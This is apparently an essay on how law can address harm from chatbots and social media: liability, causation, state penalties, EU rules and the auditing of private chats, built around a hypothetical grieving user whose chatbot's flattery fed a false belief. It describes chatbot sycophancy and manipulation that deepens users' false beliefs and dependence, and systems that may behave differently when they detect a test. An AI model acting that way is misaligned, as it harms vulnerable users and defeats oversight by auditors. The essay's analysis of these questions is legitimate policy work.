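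The First Amendment would then be the main obstacle. Invoking it alongside Section 230 is a little awkward, because the company has to present the same sentence as both somebody else's information and protected expression. A social network can do this by claiming that choosing other people's posts is itself expressive. A chatbot company would more naturally rely on its users' interest in hearing frank answers about suicide, medicine or religion, since users would lose those answers if every sad outcome led to a lawsuit. That interest is real, but it is strongest when a user asks for information and weakest when the reply contains only praise.

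Even if courts decide that a chatbot's output is speech, some claims will survive, because speakers are liable for fraud and defamation. Molko, for example, could sue the Unification Church for lying about who its recruiters were. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be a false statement about the product, such as saying that it gives impartial advice.

### Arguing cause from a transcript

Suppose Ruth's case reaches trial and the judge admits all six months of her conversations. Her experts must first show that a chatbot can cause this kind of harm at all. The judge decides whether their methods are sound enough for a jury to hear their testimony. The theory of thought reform failed this test in Steven Fishman's case.

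They would be wise to claim only that months of agreement can strengthen a false belief in someone who is grieving and sleeps badly. That is easier to defend than "chatbots cause psychosis", which goes further than the evidence, and it is all that Ruth needs. Randomised experiments already show that a model can increase false beliefs in people who were unsure, as GPT-4o did with conspiracy theories. The evidence that a false belief can then lead to a stay in hospital comes from case reports and patient records without a comparison group, so lawyers for OpenAI or any other company would challenge that step.

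The transcript matters more for specific causation, and the most useful messages are probably those in which Ruth had doubts. Suppose that in the fourth month she wrote that her son thought she was being foolish, and asked whether she should wait. The chatbot answered that she could lose the patent if she delayed, and the next morning she paid the agent $9,000. This exchange would help show causation because she was still open to a different answer when she asked, and she paid soon after the reply. A hundred messages in which the chatbot only admired the notebooks would prove less, because they wouldn't show that anything she did depended on them.

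The company's experts would search the same log for evidence that the chatbot's design did not cause Ruth's injury. They might find that the chatbot suggested in the third month that an engineer look at her battery design and Ruth changed the subject, or that she said the battery was worth a fortune before the chatbot did. If she clicked to regenerate cautious answers until she got an encouraging one, a jury may conclude that she was steering the conversation. The log would also omit influences outside the chat, such as a bad winter, a new sleeping pill or a friend who told her the idea was brilliant. Kaley's jury could consider the data from her apps alongside evidence from her therapists, her family history and five weeks of testimony.

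Each loss needs its own proof. Ruth's payment to the agent came soon after a reply and concerned exactly what the reply was about. Her three weeks in hospital came months into a period of grief and poor sleep, which could have put her there without any battery. A transcript is therefore likely to prove her financial loss best, but American negligence law is least willing to compensate her for that loss.

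### What settlement leaves undecided

Unless an appeal court reverses it, *K.G.M.* establishes that a California jury may hold a technology company responsible for worsening one person's mental health through its app's design, even when that person had other troubles and no therapist had blamed the app. It doesn't bind other courts. The case was a bellwether, a trial that helps both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth, and about 2,000 others were pending.

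The next few cases did not add to the law. According to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny*, a boy known as R.K.C. settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta without payment days before jury selection. In the autumn, two teenagers who blamed the apps for depression, anxiety and eating disorders settled with one company after another. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap was the last to settle, on 2 November, about a week after jury selection began.

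Companies have a reason to settle a claim for more than it is worth. Suppose a trial carries a one-in-ten chance of a ruling that would add $500 million to the cost of other suits. Avoiding that risk is worth $50 million to the company, while the precedent is worth nothing to the claimant. Both are better off settling, and the public never learns how the court would have ruled. Strong cases may be the most likely to settle this way, so the rulings that courts do issue could make the law look less favourable to claimants than it is.

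Garcia's suit was one of five that Character.AI agreed to settle in early 2026, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). As a result, no judge or jury will decide in her case whether a chatbot's output is speech, whether a character that seems human is a defect, or how far Google should answer for a start-up whose founders it had rehired. Character.AI, once valued at $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy that October and reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for some of the company's intellectual property.

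A bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the company, and secured lenders are paid before injured people. If $60 million were left to cover $240 million in claims, each victim would get 25 cents on the dollar, however clearly the transcript supported their case. Liability after the event is therefore a poor safeguard when the company may not exist by the time of trial. Requiring companies to carry insurance would help, and it would also give insurers their own reasons to ask how the model behaves.

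In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts had brought over their pupils' mental health, Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports. A district's losses add up from small troubles among thousands of children, and it has no single child's history, like Kaley's, to show a jury.

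## What rules can reach harm that has no single victim?

The Californian school districts sued over their own losses. A state government can also sue to punish conduct that misled or endangered the public, and it can often win without showing that the conduct injured any particular person.

### Penalties for misleading the public

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the risks that Facebook and Instagram posed to children. The state's Unfair Practices Act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 each time a company misleads consumers. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in the state used the platforms but would not have if Meta had properly told them about the risks. In March 2026 they put the number at 75,000 and chose the maximum penalty for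 each, for a total of $375 million. They didn't have to identify these children or find that Instagram had made any of them ill.

A second New Mexico case produced a far larger penalty. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026) traces the case to Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that Facebook had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but notified the users of only two apps out of thousands. The jury counted nearly 44 million violations, about twenty for every resident of the state. At $5,000 each, Meta would have owed $219 billion, so the judge cut the total to $25 billion in October 2026. Meta has signalled that it will appeal. It objected that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the company's statements, relied on them or suffered because of them.

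New Mexico needed to prove only that Facebook had misled people about what it did, so it didn't matter that Cambridge Analytica's messages had probably not swung any election. A law like this can therefore address harm with no identifiable victim, but the penalty depends heavily on what the jury counts. Hendricks notes that Meta had settled with 46 other states and two territories that summer for a total of $459 million, less than 2 percent of what New Mexico won.

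States are now using similar laws against chatbots. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Stan reports that the complaint also seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. According to Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, the attorney general had already widened an earlier investigation to consider possible criminal charges. In September the attorney general asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

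Eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also say OpenAI falsely called its product trustworthy and reliable, and they cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged and make them dependent. None of the nine states' cases has gone to trial yet.

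A deception claim can cover a chatbot's flattery only if the company said something misleading about its product. If the maker of Ruth's chatbot advertised it as reliable, the state could prove one false promise to all subscribers without reading their conversations. If the company promised nothing, or told users plainly that the chatbot tends to agree with them, the claim would probably fail however much the chatbot flattered Ruth. Companies could respond by saying as little as possible, unless another law requires them to disclose what they know.

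A ban on unfair practices fits better. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against a practice that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Under its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial, but emotional effects alone are not ordinarily enough. A changed vote would also hardly count as a consumer injury.

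In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from users' engagement. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. An investigation does not prove wrongdoing, but it can uncover internal tests that injured users would not have known to ask for.

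### Influence treated as pollution

After the $375 million verdict, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard New Mexico's other claim without a jury. The state said Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. Meta suggested comparing its business to a polluting factory, hoping to limit what the judge could order, and he adopted the comparison. In his August 2026 ruling, he treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its goods, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution. He found that this harm had spread beyond users to families, schools, hospitals and the police.

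The evidence about causation concerned the whole population. An expert estimated that 21 percent of New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. A child with a concern who sued with only that figure as evidence would lose, because the chance that social media caused that child's concern is about one in five. The judge accepted the figure as part of the proof that Meta had substantially contributed to a crisis.

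The estimate is open to doubt. It relied on a 2023 survey. The expert adjusted for other influences the survey had recorded, but unhappy teenagers may also spend more time on social media. Meta's experts testified that research had not definitively established that social media harms mental health. The judge thought their approach was too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including testimony from doctors and teachers.

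The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treatment. The state had proposed fifteen years of spending, but he allowed five, and he reduced the amount again to reflect Meta's share of the market. He also limited minors to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, stopped most notifications to them at night and during school, and told Meta to prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexual conversations with minors. Meta had expressed surprise that people did not use its chatbots as instructed, but the judge thought such misuse was "reasonably expected". PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the safeguards apply only in New Mexico and that Meta plans to appeal.

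Biedscheid refused to order any change to the recommendation algorithms because he thought it would alter what users see, and so probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. Applying nuisance law to chatbot persuasion would raise the same difficulty. A judge could fairly easily order time limits and warnings, but ordering a chatbot to agree with users less would change what it says. Section 230 would be a weaker obstacle, since the company's own model writes the replies. The lack of evidence may be a larger problem. New Mexico had surveyed its teenagers' mental health for years, but nobody has comparable records of what chatbots have done to adults like Ruth.

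### What Meta agreed to

On 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, explain that $12 billion is guaranteed and that Meta owes the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on equivalent restrictions and comparable payments. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports that Meta will pay the guaranteed money over ten years.

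Meta's main settlement would generally limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and block their use from midnight to 6 a.m., according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, JURIST reports. The main settlement still needed the judge's approval two days later. The states had argued for penalties that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026).

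The conditional payment addresses the risk that rivals will gain from Meta's restraint. Meta says in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who meet restrictions on one app "simply move to another". If its rivals join, Meta must also tighten its own limits on night-time and daily use. AI companies that make their chatbots less flattering face the same risk of losing users to rivals.

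AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* objects that Google and TikTok must now either pay about $5.3 billion and change their designs or expect a lawsuit. The complaint is fair because neither company took part in the negotiations. A legislature could impose the same limits on every company after hearing from all of them.

### When the chance of causation is 17 percent

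A penalty goes to the state and does not compensate the people who had breakdowns. Private law has a few ways to compensate people who cannot show that a particular company probably caused their injury.

Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and decades later nobody could tell which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would owe damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved it could not have made those pills.

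Market-share liability is meant for cases where the victim can't tell which company made the product that harmed her. Ruth knows which chatbot she used, but not whether it caused her breakdown. Chatbots also differ from one another much more than DES pills did. *Sindell* would be more useful against a swarm of anonymous accounts running on several companies' models, if those models were similar enough and their makers were at fault.

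The loss-of-chance doctrine comes closer to reaching such harm. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a patient's family said that a late diagnosis of lung cancer had cut his chance of survival from 39 to 25 percent. He would probably have died anyway, but the Supreme Court of Washington let the case go ahead. Under the formula that a Massachusetts court later adopted, the family would receive 14 percent of full damages, for the 14 percentage points he lost. Most American courts that accept the doctrine confine it to medical negligence, because patients go to doctors to improve their odds. The doctrine might extend to a chatbot that a company sells as a therapist.

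Proportional damages would apply the same reasoning generally. In the earlier example, 1,000 users broke down, each with a loss of $200,000 and a one-in-six chance that the chatbot was the cause. Each would receive a sixth of $200,000, or $33,333, and the company would pay $33.3 million in total, which equals the damage it did. A safeguard that prevented half of the extra breakdowns would cut the bill to $16.7 million, so the company would have a reason to buy it if it cost less than the savings.

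Under this approach, the 167 people whom the chatbot harmed would get only a sixth of their losses, while the other 833 would get $33,333 each for losses the company didn't cause. Experts and lawyers for a separate trial could easily cost each claimant more than $33,333, so the claimants would have to share one case and one set of experts.

Proportional payment can work when everyone agrees on the statistics. In 1982, employers and unions set up a compensation scheme for British nuclear workers with cancer. It pays a quarter of full compensation when the chance that radiation caused the cancer reaches 20 percent, and the full amount at 50 percent. The scheme depends on decades of radiation measurements, and nobody has measured people's exposure to flattery in a similar way.

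A court could also look at what the company gained. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero and Yotam Kaplan, two legal scholars, argue in *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm* (2024) that platforms should give up the profits they make by using personalisation to exploit their users. Claimants would have to show that the gain was wrongful and estimate its size, but they would not have to prove each person's loss. This suits tailored influence because the company can estimate the gain by comparing how many subscribers it keeps with a flattering version and how many it keeps with a plainer one.

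The company would owe very different amounts under the four rules. Suppose flattery kept 100,000 subscribers who would otherwise have left, each worth $200 in profit, and another 100,000 people would not have used the chatbot if the company had told the truth about it.

| Rule | What the company pays | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Nothing | Nobody |
| Proportional damages | $33.3 million | All 1,000 people who broke down |
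| Giving up profits | $20 million | The users who sued |
| $5,000 for each misled user, as in New Mexico | $500 million | The state |

Only proportional damages match the harm. The penalty is fifteen times the harm, though that may be about right if the state catches one such company in fifteen. Of the rules in the table, only the penalty could cover a chatbot that shifted votes without earning anything from it, and only if there was a misleading statement to consumers.

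### Companies that supply the means

An outsider may use a company's model to do the persuading. The leading American case on this kind of help from a company arose after a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, alleging that the group had used the platforms to recruit and raise money and that the platforms' algorithms had recommended its material.

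The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family had to show that the companies knowingly gave substantial assistance to the attack. In the Court's view, the companies had treated Islamic State like their billions of other users, and their algorithms were "agnostic" about content. The family had described no real connection between the platforms and this particular attack. If failing to remove the group's supporters were enough, the companies would have been liable for every attack the group committed anywhere.

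On this reasoning, a company is not responsible merely because a propagandist it has never heard of uses its model. *Taamneh* offers much less protection to a company that takes a customer's money to slip a fraudulent investment into its users' conversations, because that company knowingly chose to help with the fraud. *Taamneh* has little bearing on Ruth's case, since she blames the company's own product rather than someone else's crime. A hidden political campaign is a harder case, because persuading voters is usually lawful, so there may be no wrong for the company to assist.

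### European rules

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these laws that bans manipulation by AI as such. Article 5 covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and an authority has to establish three things:

- the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision;
- as a result, they decide something they would not otherwise have decided;
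- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since February 2025, and fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, have been possible since that August. An authority does not have to prove that the company meant to distort behaviour if its system had that effect. The European Commission's guidelines accept that a model may pick up manipulative techniques nobody intended, for example when training on human feedback rewards them. Sycophancy arises in much this way. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, which might help a seventy-one-year-old widow.

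The Commission's first draft, in 2021, mentioned only physical or psychological harm to a person. The final text adds financial harm and harm to a "group of persons", and the preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time. These changes help in a case like Ruth's, where no single reply did much damage, but they help less with a one-point shift in opinion. The guidelines discuss physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and someone whose view of a tax has changed slightly has suffered none of these. A regulator could more plausibly add up a billion small financial losses and count the total as harm.

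The Digital Services Act deals better with harm that has no single victim. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to elections, public debate and mental health, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. A company that fails to do this breaks the law even if nobody can identify a victim, and it may be fined up to 6 percent of its turnover.

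Legislators wrote these duties for services that spread or search other people's material, so they are hard to apply to a private conversation with a chatbot. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, and in early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether the stricter duties should apply to it. The duties are easier to apply to a chatbot inside a large social network. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of building Grok into its platform, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people.

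The new Product Liability Directive would help injured individuals. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. It counts software as a product and medically recognised psychological injury as damage. A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This resembles the rebuttable presumption that Hilbert proposed for American courts.

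A European Ruth could claim for her three weeks in hospital but not for the $60,000, because the directive excludes purely financial loss. Her lawyer would also have to find a defect in how the software behaves, because the law distinguishes a product from the ideas in it. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and one reader suffered a toxic reaction. The new directive's preamble similarly says that information is not a product. The eased proof still requires "likely", which means more than 17 percent, so it gives little help to someone who has only population statistics.

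### Broadcasters, a publisher and intent

Criminal courts have punished people who used mass media to promote killing, even though the courts did not trace their words to particular deaths. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal convicted Julius Streicher, publisher of the anti-Semitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, of crimes against humanity and sentenced him to death. It named no reader who had killed because of an article. It relied on his calls for the extermination of the Jews, which he kept publishing after he learned from other newspapers that the killing was under way. The same tribunal acquitted Hans Fritzsche, a senior official in Nazi radio whose broadcasts were also anti-Semitic, because it was not convinced that he meant to incite Germans to commit atrocities.

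The international tribunal for Rwanda took a similar approach to the hate radio station RTLM. In the Media Case, it convicted two of the station's founders, Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, and a newspaper editor, Hassan Ngeze, in 2003. To prove direct and public incitement to genocide, prosecutors must show that the speaker intended genocide, but not that anyone obeyed. The judges therefore did not have to decide how many of the killers acted because of the radio.

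In 2007, the appeals judges overturned much of the verdict. They upheld Nahimana's conviction for incitement because he knew or had reason to know what the station's journalists were broadcasting during the genocide and could have stopped them, as he did when they attacked United Nations peacekeepers on air. The judges reversed Barayagwiza's convictions for the broadcasts because prosecutors had not proved that he still controlled the station during the genocide.

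An executive who sees dangerous test results and does nothing is only a little like Nahimana, because Nahimana was responsible for journalists who themselves intended genocide. The tribunal accepted proof of their intent in place of proof that the broadcasts had worked. When a chatbot's influence is a by-product of training, nobody has that intent. These cases would apply directly only if someone told a model to incite killing, and even then the incitement would have to be public. A million private messages, each worded for one person, might not count as public.

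### Evidence from private conversations

Anyone could tune in to RTLM, and its broadcasts survive on tape. A chatbot's conversations with a million people are private, so an authority has to get evidence of what it tells them some other way. Researchers can learn a good deal from outside. Timoneda staged thousands of conversations with scripted users, and the Princeton team sent questions through real people's accounts. But a scripted user cannot easily have six months of shared history with the chatbot, and a system may behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test.

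Real conversations avoid both problems, but auditors need a lot of them. Anthropic's researchers found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, an auditor who reads 1,000 random conversations has a 46 percent chance of finding no such case, and would need to read about 3,900 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. To detect reliably that a model update had raised the rate by 50 percent, an auditor would need roughly 100,000 conversations from each version. Only another model could read that many, with people checking a sample of its decisions.

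Courts can obtain chat transcripts by the million. In newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a higher judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI objected that this invaded its users' privacy, which is a reasonable concern because a conversation about a dead engineer's notebooks may identify his widow even without her name. An auditor can reduce the risk by searching the conversations on the company's own computers and taking away only the totals.

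A company's internal experiments may be more useful to an auditor than its transcripts. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later said that users in its small-scale tests had seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. An auditor who saw both results before the release could have asked why the company was going ahead.

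Meta's settlement is one model for such access. It lets an independent auditor consult Meta's staff, examine its systems and raw data, and report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Bansal and Hendrix quote an expert who expects the reports to stay confidential, which would leave parents unable to judge the platforms for themselves. In New Mexico, Judge Biedscheid refused to appoint a monitor because the state's standards were too vague, but he required Meta to keep its data open to researchers and let university review boards, not Meta, decide who qualifies.

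Access rules need penalties behind them. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Companies have more reason to resist sharing private conversations, which are more sensitive than public data and more valuable to them.

### Speech and overreach

Officials could use any of these powers to favour their own side. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general accused Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta of possible deceptive practices because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He relied on consumer protection law, the same kind of law that states now use against false claims about safety. The threat of a fine of billions of dollars can make a company change its chatbot's answers even if the official never wins the case.

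The danger is much smaller if a rule requires the same test of the chatbot whichever side a user is on, such as checking whether it gives voters of both parties the same account of a candidate. Judges would also have to limit penalties. At the $25 billion hearing, Meta argued that a massive fine would violate constitutional limits on excessive fines, and an appeals court may well agree when the state has not measured the harm.

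A court can block even a duty to publish information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court found that these parts probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A duty to report how often a model endorses a set of plainly false statements should be easier to defend because it requires a measurement, but the statements would have to avoid live political disputes.

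No such test would catch a chatbot that moves votes with accurate facts chosen to favour one side. Rather than ban this kind of persuasion, a government could require the company to tell users when someone has instructed or paid it to argue for a side. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, users barely noticed the hidden arguments, so they would have needed that notice to know the chatbot was arguing for one side.
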